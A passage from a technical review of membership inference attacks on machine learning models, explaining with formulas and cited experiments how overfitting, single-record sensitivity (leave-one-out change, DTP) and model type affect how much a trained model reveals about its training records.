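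For neural networks, whether the gap or density better predicts attack success depends on the measure of success. The gap is also the better predictor of AUC (1.0 against 0.67), but density is better for recall (1.0 against 0.52) and precision (1.0 against 0.35). This reversal may come from differences between the studies, because each measure was reported by a partly different set of them. Attack precision on neural networks was 63.1%, 62.8% and 67.7% from the smallest gaps to the largest, which is hardly a trend.

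The result for trees comes from 33 scenarios in three studies. In the larger set of 71 tree scenarios with a known gap, 52 had a gap under 17.4 points. A factor that barely varies in a sample cannot predict much in it, even if it would matter a lot over a wider range, so the low importance of the gap for trees may partly reflect which trees researchers attacked.

### How much weight the pooled estimates can bear

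Most of the pooled scenarios involve neural networks, and there is little evidence on other model types. Every estimate for k-nearest neighbours and naive Bayes comes from one study, as does every estimate for regression in the table of gaps. Some intervals are too wide to be useful. The interval for attack precision on trees with a small gap, which the reviewers estimated from one scenario, runs from 54.4% to 109.5%, although precision cannot exceed 100%.

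That one study appears to be the 2018 experiment by Truex and colleagues. The k-nearest-neighbours estimates in the table of gaps are 55.9%, 59.6% and 58.0%. The first two match the attack's scores on that model type with 20 and 50 shopper profiles in the experiment, and the third matches the average of its scores with 10 and 100 profiles. The meta-analysis's three figures for attack precision on trees by gap (81.9%, 73.9% and 92.2%) also match the experiment's results exactly. For these two model types, the pooled estimates repeat earlier evidence and cannot confirm it. The same study supplied some of the neural network results, so Google's models of unknown type, which Truex and colleagues listed under "NN", may have entered the pool as neural networks.

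The comparison of trees with neural networks has broader support, but much of it comes from comparing results from one group of papers with results from another. Differences in the attacks these papers used are a particular worry because the reviewers adjusted for the dataset, the study, the density and the gap, but not for the attack. Giving each study its own baseline only partly corrects for this, since one paper may try several attacks. When another research team implemented 77 attacks, average accuracy over the target models ranged from 50% for the weakest to 90% for the strongest.

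A smaller problem is that the reviewers used the same results to set the bands and to estimate the differences between them. They set the limits by recursive partitioning, which searches for the cut-offs that leave the least variation in attack success within each band, so new data would probably show smaller differences.

Published experiments are also a selected sample, because researchers have little reason to write up an attack that fails and can choose datasets and training settings on which it works. Each of the 111 papers with measured results reported at least one attack that beat guessing. In 81.1% of them an attack reached 75% or more on some measure, and in 50.5% one reached 90%. This selection probably distorts the differences between model types, because a weak result on naive Bayes can appear in a paper as a contrast to a strong result on a tree, while a paper about one neural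 network depends on the attack succeeding. The weaker results of Pêra and colleagues in 2026 suggest that the pooled AUC of 61% is too high for ordinary tabular data, although their attacks missed some signal. Jebreel and colleagues go further and judge that published attacks are weak threats under realistic conditions.

The meta-analysis's literature search ended less than a year after LiRA appeared, so the pool consists mainly of older attacks and average measures. None of the pooled estimates is a true positive rate at a low false positive rate. They would therefore miss cases like the one Hellmich (2026) describes, in which attacks on medical AI models failed on much of the data but linked some patients to the models with almost 100% certainty. The meta-analysis cannot show whether trees or neural networks expose more people in that way.

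### Forecasts from the trained model itself

More recent experiments avoid some of these problems by training many models under the same conditions. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) reports on more than 1,000 models with the same training and test sets. Attack success, measured as the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate, rose clearly with the gap between training and test accuracy. Among models with the same gap, attacks tended to do better on those with higher test accuracy. Attack success followed a smoother trend when plotted against the gap in loss than against the gap in accuracy. These results support the meta-analysis's finding that the gap is the main predictor of attack accuracy on neural networks, and extend it to the stricter measure.

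An auditor can also predict LiRA's success without shadow models by running an attack on the same model that uses only the loss and takes much less compute. According to *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025), the share of non-members that this attack correctly identifies strongly predicts the share of members that LiRA finds. A single line fitted to image classifiers also worked for networks that classify film reviews and news articles, networks trained on census, hospital and purchase records, and networks that predict house prices and bicycle rentals, though it moderately overestimated their risk. The paper recommends adjusting the line's slope once for each family of tasks.

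All the text and tabular models in that test were neural networks, so it is unknown whether the same line would hold for decision trees. There is some reason to doubt it, because trees with small gaps were more exposed than neural networks with similar gaps. An auditor who uses the line for a decision tree would be assuming that model type adds nothing to the forecast.

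## Overfitting as an explanation

The simplest explanation for why some model types are more exposed to membership inference than others is that they overfit more. A model overfits when it fits its training records better than new records from the same population, and the generalisation gap measures the difference. This explanation assumes that model types trained on the same data end up with different gaps, and that a larger gap makes members easier to tell from non-members.

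The first premise is well supported. Across the nine tabular datasets of Pêra and colleagues, the average gap ranged from 7.5 points for naive Bayes to 26.8 points for XGBoost.

The weak form of the second premise is that a larger gap helps an attacker. The strong form is that the gap alone determines how much a model leaks, so two model types with the same gap are equally exposed and a model without a gap exposes nobody. Only the strong form would make overfitting the whole explanation. Theory supports the weak form, but both theory and experiments contradict the strong one.

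### From the gap to the attacker's advantage

Yeom and colleagues define the attacker's advantage in their coin-flip game as

advantage = 2 × Pr(the attacker guesses right) − 1.

This equals the true positive rate minus the false positive rate.

Their theorem concerns the general form of the correctness attack, in which the attacker answers "non-member" with probability loss/B and B is the upper limit of the loss. This attacker answers "non-member" to new records at a rate equal to their average loss divided by B, and to training records at a rate equal to theirs divided by B. The difference between these rates is the advantage:

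advantage = (average loss on new records − average loss on training records) / B.

For the correctness attack itself, B is 1 and the average loss is the error rate, so the advantage equals the generalisation gap. The attack's accuracy also follows directly from the rules of the game. Half the records are members, and the attacker is right about those that the model classifies correctly, a share equal to the training accuracy. The other half are non-members, and the attacker is right about those that the model gets wrong, a share equal to 1 minus the test accuracy. So

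attack accuracy = ½ × training accuracy + ½ × (1 − test accuracy) = ½ + gap/2.

An attacker who knows the true label can therefore infer membership with at least 60% accuracy from any type of model whose training accuracy is 20 points above its test accuracy.

Yeom and colleagues also analyze regression models, which predict a number. Suppose the model's errors follow a bell curve centered on zero that is twice as wide for new records as for training records. The best attacker answers "member" when the size of the error is below the point where the two curves cross. This rule correctly identifies 82.6% of members and wrongly flags 50.3% of non-members, an advantage of 32.3 percentage points. The advantage is 0 when the curves are equally wide and approaches 100 points as the ratio of their widths grows.

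They tested this on ridge regressions (linear models with a penalty on large weights) and decision trees, using data on gene expression in rats, patients' doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and Netflix ratings. When the attacker knew the width of both curves, the measured advantage followed the theoretical one for both model types. This is good evidence for the overfitting explanation, since the same theory held for two very different learning algorithms. But the attacker used only the size of the error, so the test could not have detected whether either model type leaks information in other ways.

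In neural networks, leakage also grows with the generalisation gap. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, attacked an image classifier after every ten passes through its training data and found that attack accuracy and the gap rose together. When they gave 10% of the training images random labels, which the network could fit only by memorising them, their best attack improved from 82.0% to 87.5%.

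The formula guarantees an advantage only on average, and almost nothing at a strict false positive rate, where the attacker has to discard accusations at random. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the true positive rate is 0.1% × training accuracy / test accuracy. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* reports LiRA's results on one image classifier at several stages of training:

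| Stage | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap | Correctness attack, members found | LiRA, members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped early | 86.0 | 68.3 | 17.7 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Fully trained | 100.0 | 76.8 | 23.2 | 0.13 | 18.28 |

All figures are percentages except the gap, which is in percentage points, and the last two columns use a false positive rate of 0.1%. The gap and the correctness attack's results are calculated from the published accuracies. Between the two stages, the gap grew by about a third, while the share of members that LiRA found grew more than a hundredfold. The early model was clearly overfitted, yet LiRA could identify hardly any of its members with confidence. Overfitting is therefore enough for an attack to beat guessing on average, but not to identify individuals reliably.

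### What the gap leaves unexplained

If the gap alone determined how much a model leaks, the best attack would beat the correctness attack by the same margin, if any, on every model type. Long and colleagues ran the same attack on three model types using purchase data, so their results allow a check. They did not make this comparison, so the gap, the correctness attack's accuracy and the margin are calculated here from their published accuracies.

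| Model | Gap (points) | Correctness attack (%) | Long and colleagues' attack (%) | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 35.7 | 67.8 | 85.3 | 17.5 |
| Logistic regression | 37.6 | 68.8 | 78.9 | 10.1 |
| Naive Bayes | 14.4 | 57.2 | 59.6 | 2.4 |

The gap explains part of the ranking. Naive Bayes has by far the smallest gap and leaks least. But the attack was 25.7 points more accurate against the neural network than against naive Bayes, and the difference in gaps accounts for only 10.6 of those points. Logistic regression has a slightly larger gap than the neural network, yet the attack on it was about 6 points less accurate.

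The excess depends on the attack as well as the model, so another attack might give different figures. The attack accuracies come from only 100 target records, and the 2.4 points for naive Bayes could easily be chance. Long and colleagues rounded every probability to the middle of one of 100 equal bins, which hides small changes near 0 and 1. Naive Bayes tends to output probabilities near those limits when it multiplies hundreds of features together, as it did here, so the rounding may have hidden some of its leakage. None of these caveats explains why the neural network leaked more than a logistic regression with a larger gap.

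The neural network they trained on the Adult census data shows the same thing on a smaller scale. It was 0.1 percentage points more accurate on new records than on its training records, so the correctness attack would have done no better than guessing, but their attack reached 53.4%.

### Matching the whole distribution

The generalisation gap compares two averages, whereas an attacker can use any difference between the model's outputs on members and on non-members. In *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*, Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) use the term "distributional generalisation" for a model's ability to produce the same distribution of outputs on both groups. They proved that the best possible attacker's advantage equals the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is the largest difference, over all sets of outputs, between the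 probability that a member's output falls in the set and the probability that a non-member's does. The best attacker answers "member" exactly when the output falls in the set with the largest difference.

A model can leak membership even when it is equally accurate on members and non-members. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of each group. When it classifies a member correctly, it always gives the correct class a probability of 0.99. When it classifies a non-member correctly, it gives the correct class 0.99 half the time and 0.70 the other half. The accuracy gap is zero, so the correctness attack does no better than guessing. But an attacker who answers "member" whenever the correct class has a probability of 0.99 catches 90% of members and wrongly flags 45% of non-members. That is an advantage of 45 points, or an accuracy of 72.5%.

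Yeom and colleagues' result for the correctness attack is a special case of this condition. If the attacker can see only whether the prediction is right, there are two possible outputs, and the distance between the distributions is the size of the gap, so a model with no gap leaks nothing to that attacker. An attacker who sees probabilities can do better, and one who also knows how hard each record is to predict can do better still. This could explain why the neural network leaked more than the logistic regression on the purchase data. The two models were almost equally accurate, so the network's additional leakage must have come from its probabilities.

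The gap can have the opposite sign. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) describes a theoretical case in which a model fits its training records worse than new ones, so members stand out by their unusually large errors. The correctness attack would then do worse than guessing, so an attacker would do better by reversing its answers.

The condition must also hold within each subgroup of the population, because differences between subgroups can cancel out. Suppose the model is highly confident on 80% of members and 60% of non-members in one half of the population, and the figures are reversed in the other half. Overall it is highly confident on 70% of each, and the two distributions match. An attacker who knows which half a person belongs to still has an advantage of 20 percentage points in each half.

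Kulynych and colleagues looked for differences in the attacker's advantage between two subgroups of synthetic data, using a logistic regression and two small neural networks. One subgroup had 2,500 training records and the other had between 100 and 2,500. The attacker's advantage against the networks differed significantly between the subgroups at every size, even when both had 2,500 records. Against the logistic regression, it differed significantly only when the second subgroup had 100 records. The differences were small, about a percentage point, but they depended on the model type even though all three models had close to 100% test accuracy.

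Using distributional generalisation to define "overfitting" as any difference between a model's outputs on members and non-members would make the strong form of the second premise true, but it would no longer explain anything. The best attacker's advantage is by definition a measure of that difference. We would still need to explain why some learning algorithms produce a larger difference than others, which is what overfitting was supposed to explain.

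### Equal gaps within one model type

Training settings can affect leakage and the gap between training and test accuracy differently, even when the model type stays the same. In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) trained a DenseNet, a type of convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with several techniques that usually reduce overfitting. They attacked each version using its loss and the uncertainty of its predictions, and measured the attack's advantage at the best possible threshold. The gaps below are calculated from the accuracies they report.

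| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.97 | 87.91 | 12.1 | 22.1 |
| Label smoothing | 99.99 | 86.47 | 13.5 | 37.0 |
| Weight penalty and 25% dropout | 99.85 | 91.78 | 8.1 | 15.4 |
| Weight penalty and 50% dropout | 91.97 | 84.89 | 7.1 | 7.5 |

Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. Raising that share from 25% to 50% reduced the gap by only one point but halved the advantage. Label smoothing trains the network to predict with slightly less than full certainty. It added 1.5 points to the gap and 15 points to the advantage, and Khalil and colleagues suggest that it leaves a recognisable pattern in the predictions on training records. Against the last model in the table, the attacks did barely better than the correctness attack would have.

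On the 100-class purchase data, the same techniques produced gaps that matched the advantage much more closely. Nine versions of a fully connected network had gaps between 0.5 and 10.6 points. The advantage exceeded the gap by less than 4 points in every version except the one with label smoothing, where the difference was 5.8 points. How well the gap measures leakage therefore varies with the data and the training method, even between neural networks.

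*Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* gives a more extreme example. Without data augmentation (random alterations to the training images), the classifier had a gap of 23.5 points, and LiRA found 19.6% of its members at a 0.1% false positive rate. When the researchers also trained it on mirrored images, the gap rose to 26.2 points, but LiRA found only 4.5% at the same false positive rate. Among their more than 1,000 models, all with the same architecture, attack success varied up to tenfold at a given gap.

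By contrast, *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* uses a loss-based predictor of LiRA's success that remained reliable for networks saved at many stages of training, with generalization gaps from almost zero to more than 50 points.

### Leakage from models that generalise well

Yeom and colleagues proved that a model can reveal membership almost completely without overfitting, using a rigged training algorithm. For each training record, the algorithm uses secret keys to generate a few extra inputs and labels that look random, and trains the model on these too. An attacker who has the keys generates the same inputs for a person's record and checks whether the model returns the expected labels. With three keys and ten classes, a non-member passes this check by chance about once in a thousand times. The model behaves normally for ordinary users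 because they almost never send such inputs. In a test on handwritten digits, the gap between training and test accuracy was at most 5 points, but the attacker's advantage was at least 90 points once the network was large enough. Accuracy on the digits fell by 1.4 points.

This proof that overfitting is not necessary for leakage depends on a dishonest trainer. In *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018) showed that honestly trained networks leak too. They picked out records that looked unusual and compared the target model's output on each with the outputs of models trained without it. Among 20,000 images of handwritten digits, they found 16 whose membership they could infer in 73.9% of the models, with a precision of 93.4%. For five patients in a cancer dataset, the precision was 88.9%, but the attack worked in only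 3.2% of the models. Even with a penalty on large weights, they could still infer the membership of one image with 100% precision in 34% of the models.

Sixteen images in 20,000 would hardly change an attack's average accuracy, so a small gap was a fair guide to the average risk in these models but a poor one for those 16 images. Khalil and colleagues found a similar concentration of risk in the CIFAR-10 network with 25% dropout. The members easiest to identify at a 1% false positive rate were mostly at the edges of their classes, such as a cat partly hidden by a red net.

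Theoretical work shows that in some problems a learner cannot be accurate without leaking information about its training data. *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓp Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that minimise a convex loss, one with no misleading local minima, as logistic regression does. A training record is traceable if an attacker can recognise it from the trained parameters at a fixed low false positive rate. For each family of problems the paper considers, there is a threshold for the loss on new data. On some problems in the family, every learner that gets below the threshold without using more data than it needs leaves a constant fraction of its training records traceable. In the families that include ordinary Euclidean distance, the threshold roughly matches the best loss possible under differential privacy,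 a formal limit on how much any one record can affect the result. Learners that accept a higher loss can avoid leaving any record traceable. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) starts from a related result and shows that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct whole training records.

These results concern the hardest problems in each family, so they do not imply that every accurate logistic regression leaks. Voitovych and colleagues also prove an upper limit for classification. If a family of classifiers has VC dimension d, a measure of how complex a pattern it can fit, then at most on the order of d × log²(n) of the n training records are traceable. That is a small share of the data when n is much larger than d. This limit is consistent with the low attack accuracy that the 2023 meta-analysis found on dense data, which have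 many records relative to their number of features and classes.

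## Sensitivity to a single training record

According to Truex and colleagues, a model leaks little if no single training record can move its decision boundary, the border between its classes, very far. They use this sensitivity, rather than overfitting, to explain the differences between model types. Naive Bayes resists attack because it pools all the records in a class. A decision tree uses combinations of features, so one record with a new combination can add a whole branch.

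One of their experiments suggests that naive Bayes's resilience is due to the target model, not to a badly designed attack. They attacked the same CIFAR-10 targets with every combination of four types of shadow model and four types of attack model. Attack accuracy stayed between 50.0% and 50.6% against naive Bayes but ranged from 60.5% to 90.5% against the decision tree. An attacker with poorly chosen shadow models can therefore miss much of a tree's leakage, but no combination revealed more than slight leakage from naive Bayes.

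However, they did not measure how far any record moves a decision boundary. That measurement would also miss some of the exposure, because an attacker who sees probabilities can use changes that leave every predicted label the same.

### Measuring the effect of one record

The leave-one-out change measures the whole effect of a training record t on a model's output for t. It is the difference between the outputs of two models queried with t, one trained on a dataset that includes t and the other on the same dataset without it. If training involves chance, as it does for neural networks, the comparison needs many models of each kind.

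An attacker can use the leave-one-out change only if it stands out from variation with other causes. The attacker usually does not know the rest of the training data or a network's random initial weights. If these unknowns typically move a probability by 0.1, a leave-one-out change of 0.01 is too small to detect, but if they move it by 0.001, the same change reveals membership. If the attacker knows every other record and the algorithm uses no randomness, the attacker can train the model with and without the record and see which version matches the target, so even a tiny change reveals membership.

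For this reason, *Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning* (Ye, Borovykh and colleagues, 2023) compares the full distributions of outputs with and without the record, not just their averages. The best possible attack on the output is the likelihood ratio test between these distributions, which LiRA approximates with two bell curves. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) formalises the link between memorisation and membership inference. It starts from a standard memorisation score, the change in a model's loss on a record when that record replaces another in the training data. Using an attacker's yes-or-no rule instead of the loss turns the score into the attacker's advantage on that record.

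Long and colleagues proposed a measure called differential training privacy (DTP). Write p(y | x) for the probability that the model trained on all the data gives class y on input x, and p₋(y | x) for the probability from the model trained without t. Record t has ε-differential training privacy if, for every possible input x and every class y,

e^−ε × p₋(y | x) ≤ p(y | x) ≤ e^ε × p₋(y | x).

The record's DTP is the smallest ε for which this holds, so a higher value means more risk. The formula resembles that of differential privacy, but DTP describes one record in one training set rather than giving a guarantee about every possible dataset. Nobody can check every possible input, so Long and colleagues also define a pointwise version (PDTP) that uses only t's own features as input. Computing it requires training one extra model per record. PDTP can never exceed DTP, so a high PDTP shows that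 a record is at risk, but a record with a low PDTP may still be at risk.

Their definition bounds the logarithm of a ratio, so a DTP of 1 means that some probability changes by a factor of e, about 2.7. Their formula for calculating the metric takes the largest ratio without a logarithm. It uses either the ratio or its inverse, whichever is larger, so the result could never be below 1. They report averages as low as 0.03, so the reported values must be logarithms.

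### Naive Bayes, worked through

Suppose one class in a naive Bayes model's training data contains 100 shoppers, 20 of whom bought a certain product. Laplace smoothing adds 1 to the count and, for a yes-or-no feature, 2 to the total, so that no estimate is zero. The estimated purchase frequency in this class is (20 + 1)/(100 + 2) = 0.206. Removing one of the 20 buyers lowers it by about 4%, to (19 + 1)/(99 + 2) = 0.198.

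Now suppose only one shopper in the class bought the product. The estimate is 2/102 = 0.0196 with that shopper's record and 1/101 = 0.0099 without it, so removing the record roughly halves the estimate. Without smoothing, removing the record would reduce the estimate to zero, and the model would give the class zero probability for this shopper.

Naive Bayes multiplies these estimates, so small changes accumulate. If the shopper made ten purchases that nobody else in the class made, including the record multiplies the class's likelihood by about 1.98¹⁰, or roughly 900. A model that gave the correct class a probability of 10% without the record would give it 99% with the record. If 20 of the 100 shoppers had made each of the ten purchases, including the record would multiply the likelihood by only 1.5 and raise the probability from 10% to 14%. Naive Bayes can therefore expose an unusual person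 even when it leaks little about most people.

The effect of including a record also grows with the number of features. In a class of n records, including a record raises the logarithm of each yes-or-no estimate by about 1/n, averaged over the members of the class. This average hardly depends on how common the feature is, unless it is very rare, because the estimate for a less common feature changes more, but the feature applies to fewer people. With m features, the logarithm of the likelihood rises by about m/n on average. With 14 features and a class of 5,000, the likelihood rises by about 0.3%. With 836 features and a class of 100, roughly the situation in Long and colleagues' purchase data, m/n is about 8, so the likelihood rises by a factor in the thousands, although smoothing reduces this for rare purchases.

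Even such a large change in likelihood noticeably affects the output only if two classes are close in probability. Multiplying 836 estimates usually puts one class ahead by a much wider margin, so its probability stays near 1 with or without the record. This may be why the attack on naive Bayes succeeded on only a minority of the shoppers.

A large training set does not remove the risk to unusual people. Long and colleagues trained naive Bayes on 1.6 million records from the American Community Survey to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from age, marital status, race and gender. The highest DTP of any record was 3.09, which corresponds to a 22-fold change in some prediction. Removing that record reduced the highest DTP to 0.65. Removing the next riskiest record brought it back to around 3, and it rose and fell repeatedly as more records were removed.

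Deleting exposed records can expose others, which later researchers have called the privacy onion effect. For example, if two people in a class of 100 share a rare feature value, removing either one reduces the smoothed estimate for that value by about a third. Removing the other then halves what remains.

### Linear models, worked through

For linear regression fitted by least squares, the leave-one-out change has an exact formula. Let y be a record's label, ŷ the model's prediction for it after training with the record, and ŷ₋ the prediction after training without it. Then

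ŷ = ŷ₋ + h × (y − ŷ₋).

In least-squares linear regression, adding a record to the training data moves the model's prediction for that record a fraction h of the way from the leave-one-out prediction to the record's label. This fraction, called the record's leverage, equals xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, where x holds the record's features and X those of all training records. Leverage lies between 0 and 1, does not depend on the labels, and is larger for records with unusual features. The leverages of all training records add up to the number of parameters, so the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of records.

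The table applies this to two cases from the early experiments, counting one parameter per feature. The first case is the size of Truex and colleagues' Adult sample, and the second is the size of Long and colleagues' purchase data.

| | 14 parameters, 10,000 records | 836 parameters, 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Average leverage | 0.14% | 83.6% |
| Prediction for a record labelled 1, if it would be 0.300 without the record | 0.301 | 0.885 |
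| Share of the squared error that including the record removes | 0.3% | 97% |
| Accuracy of the best attack on a typical record | 50.7% | about 86% |

Splitting categorical variables such as occupation into separate columns would add parameters in the first case, but even 100 parameters would bring the average leverage to only 1%.

The last row accounts for variation from the other training records. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026) derives how a fixed record's error varies when the rest of the data are a fresh random sample, assuming normally distributed features and noise. In large samples, the standard deviation of the leave-one-out error is close to σ√(h/(1 − h)), where σ is the typical distance of labels from the true line. The row applies this result to a record of average leverage whose label lies σ from the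 line, and assumes an attacker who knows both distributions. The record's own effect is very small compared with the variation from the other records when the model has 14 parameters, but outweighs it when the model has 836.

Their analysis also identifies which records are most exposed. To a first approximation, the expected difference between a record's squared error without and with its inclusion in training is

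2 × ε² × d / (n − p),

where n is the number of records, p the number of parameters, ε the distance of the record's label from the true line, and d a measure of how far its features lie from the population average. The two factors multiply, so a person with very unusual features but a predictable label is not much exposed, and neither is a person with ordinary features and a moderately surprising label. The difference also shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the dataset grows.

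Logistic regression has no exact formula of this kind. Dorseuil and colleagues use an approximation with a weighted leverage, which weights each record in proportion to q(1 − q), where q is the record's predicted probability. The average leverage is again the number of parameters divided by the number of records, as long as the model has a finite best fit.

That condition fails in the purchase example. If a straight boundary separates two classes perfectly, larger weights always reduce the loss, so an unpenalised logistic regression has no finite optimum. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, proved that with normally distributed features and large samples this happens almost certainly once the ratio of parameters to records passes a threshold. The threshold is 0.5 when the two classes are equally common and the features carry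 no information about them. It falls to about 0.255 when 90% of records belong to one class, and falls further as the features become more informative. Shopping records are not normally distributed and the purchase task had ten classes, but its ratio of 0.836 is far above both thresholds, and Long and colleagues' logistic regression did classify every training record correctly. The 84% therefore indicates that the model can fit each record individually, but it does not estimate how far a logistic regression's probabilities will move, which depends on the weight penalty or on when training stops.

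Tan, LeJeune and colleagues (2022), in *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization*, deal with the case of a weight penalty. The model's score is the weighted sum before the logistic function turns it into a probability. If v is the score that a record would get without being in the training data, its score after training with the record behaves like the w that minimises

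γ × loss(w) + ½(w − v)².

The first term pulls the score towards the label, while the second holds it near v. The number γ sets the strength of the pull and depends on the data, the number of parameters and the penalty. Replacing the logistic loss with half the squared error gives the least-squares rule again, with h = γ/(1 + γ).

When γ = 2 and a record's label is 1, training on the record raises a score of −1 (a probability of 27%) to 0 (50%). If the score without training is already 3, the probability rises only from 95.3% to 95.6%. As in least squares, training on a record changes its prediction most when the model would otherwise get it wrong. The result holds in the limit of large datasets with normally distributed features, but Tan and colleagues found that simulations with about 500 training records closely matched the predicted distributions. They also found that a stronger penalty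 makes attacks less accurate, though beyond some point it makes the model worse on new records.

The ratio of parameters to records may also explain why the accuracy of attacks on logistic regression varied so much in Truex and colleagues' results, from near guessing on Adult to over 90% on the purchase data with 100 profiles. Multiclass logistic regression has a separate set of weights for each class, so going from 10 to 100 profiles multiplies the number of parameters by ten while the number of records stays the same.

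### How well the measure predicts attacks

Long and colleagues measured PDTP for the three model types they attacked. The table gives the average PDTP of the attacked records, the corresponding change in probability, and the correlation between a record's PDTP and the accuracy of their main attack on it.

| Data and model | Average PDTP | Equivalent change | Correlation with attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
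| Purchase, neural network | 3.40 | 30-fold | 0.77 |
| Purchase, logistic regression | 2.89 | 18-fold | 0.81 |
| Purchase, naive Bayes | 0.90 | 2.5-fold | 0.92 |
| Adult, neural network | 0.58 | 1.8-fold | 0.46 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.15 | 1.16-fold | 0.00 |
| Adult, naive Bayes | 0.03 | 1.03-fold | 0.52 |

The six models rank in the same order by average PDTP as by attack accuracy. This includes the neural network and the logistic regression on the purchase data, which the generalisation gap ranks in the wrong order. This is the best evidence that sensitivity to single records explains something about model types that overfitting does not. The evidence is not fully independent, because the attack also compares models trained with and without the record, so PDTP and the attack partly capture the same thing.

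PDTP also helps identify which individual records are vulnerable. Long and colleagues ran three attacks on the purchase network and recorded the best accuracy that any of them achieved on each record. This accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with PDTP. For records with a PDTP above 1, it was always above 60%, and it was above 80% for 85% of them. They therefore suggested, as a rule of thumb, not publishing a classifier if any training record has a DTP above 1.

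The correlations with the three individual attacks were 0.49, 0.51 and 0.77, so part of the 0.89 comes from choosing the best attack for each record afterwards. The choice matters because even the strongest attack can fail on a clearly exposed record. On one such record it did no better than guessing, while the weaker shadow-model attack was right 94% of the time. The lack of correlation for logistic regression on Adult is less worrying, because the attack there was close to guessing and most of the differences between records were probably noise.

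Calculating leave-one-out changes directly takes a lot of computation. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) notes that the original method of estimating memorisation requires thousands of trained models. Ye and colleagues avoid most of the training by treating a very wide neural network as a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions have an exact formula. For one set of comparisons, this cut computing time from 100 GPU hours to 40 GPU minutes. Their estimates correlated strongly with attack success and with the changes they measured by retraining real networks.

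Dorseuil and colleagues estimate each record's risk from a single trained model. The last layer of most neural networks is linear, so they calculate each record's leverage in that layer and combine it with the record's error. They tested this score on eight combinations of data and model. They used LiRA with 200 shadow models to find the 1% of records most at risk, then counted how many of these were among the 5% with the highest scores. Choosing 5% of records at random would find about 5% of the most at-risk records.

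| Data and model | Found by the loss alone (%) | Found by the leverage score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| House prices, neural network | 52.2 | 74.9 |
| House prices, ridge regression | 12.3 | 13.3 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 53.7 | 62.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 23.5 | 36.8 |
| Blood cell images, linear model on a pretrained network | 74.3 | 90.4 |
| Film reviews, linear model on a pretrained network | 10.7 | 8.2 |

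The score beat the loss in seven of the eight combinations. It did badly on ridge regression, the model closest to the theory, perhaps because there is hardly any risk to rank when a regression has few parameters and thousands of records. It was also less effective at finding the records most vulnerable to RMIA, an attack that tests how the loss changes when another record replaces the target, rather than when the target is absent.

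*On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (2025) compares two types of image generator using uniform stability, which measures how much removing one record can change a model's output. From this it derives limits on an attacker's advantage against each type. Sensitivity also differs between neural networks that share the same basic design. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) compares networks with and without batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. The networks were trained with 10% of labels deliberately wrong. Almost all the mislabelled records had a high leave-one-out influence in networks with batch normalisation, while their influence varied much more in networks without it.

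### Could a different query reveal more?

PDTP covers only an attacker who queries the model with the target's own record. Long and colleagues show that a different query can, in principle, reveal more. They construct a classifier, much like the one Yeom and colleagues trained, whose output on one special input depends on whether record t was in the training data. Querying that input can expose t even if t's PDTP is low.

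To rule this out for ordinary algorithms, they introduced a property called training stability. Removing a record from the training set changes the probability the model assigns to its true label, given its features, by some factor. An algorithm is δ-training stable if removing the record never changes any prediction, on any input, by more than this factor or δ, whichever is larger. If δ is close to 1, querying the record itself is essentially the worst case, and an auditor can use PDTP to bound DTP.

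Long and colleagues proved that naive Bayes has this property, as does a broader family of models that includes Bayesian networks and Markov models. They also proved it, with δ = 4/3, for random decision trees, whose questions do not depend on the training data. They could not determine whether logistic regression, neural networks or support vector machines have it. Ordinary decision trees are difficult to analyse because removing one record can change the questions. K-nearest neighbours provably lacks the property.

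The proof for naive Bayes is less reassuring than it sounds, because δ depends on the data. Without smoothing, for m features, n records and a smallest class of c records, it is

δ = (c/(c − 1))^(m−1) × n/(n − 1).

With 14 features, 1,000 records and a smallest class of 100, δ is 1.14, which is a useful limit. With 836 features, δ is about 4,400, which allows another query to change by a factor of thousands even if the direct query barely changes. The limit is even looser with Laplace smoothing. Naive Bayes therefore has meaningful training stability only if it has few features relative to the size of its classes.

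There is no such proof for neural networks, but Ye and colleagues provide evidence. In their Gaussian process model, leakage about a record has a stationary point at the record itself, so it barely changes when the query is altered very slightly. In experiments on images, this point was the maximum, and additional queries revealed almost no further information. In real networks, the queries that leaked most were the record or very slight alterations of it. An attacker therefore probably loses little by querying a neural network with the target record itself.

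### Records with near-copies

For every model type, the leave-one-out change can understate the exposure of a record that has a near-copy in the training data. Removing the record changes little, because the model still learns almost the same thing from the copy. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, calculated how each training record influenced a small language model's predictions on itself and on every other record. Near-duplicates had much less influence on the model's predictions for themselves, yet an attacker could come close to extracting their text from the model. Meeus and colleagues found similar patterns for near-duplicates in CIFAR-10.

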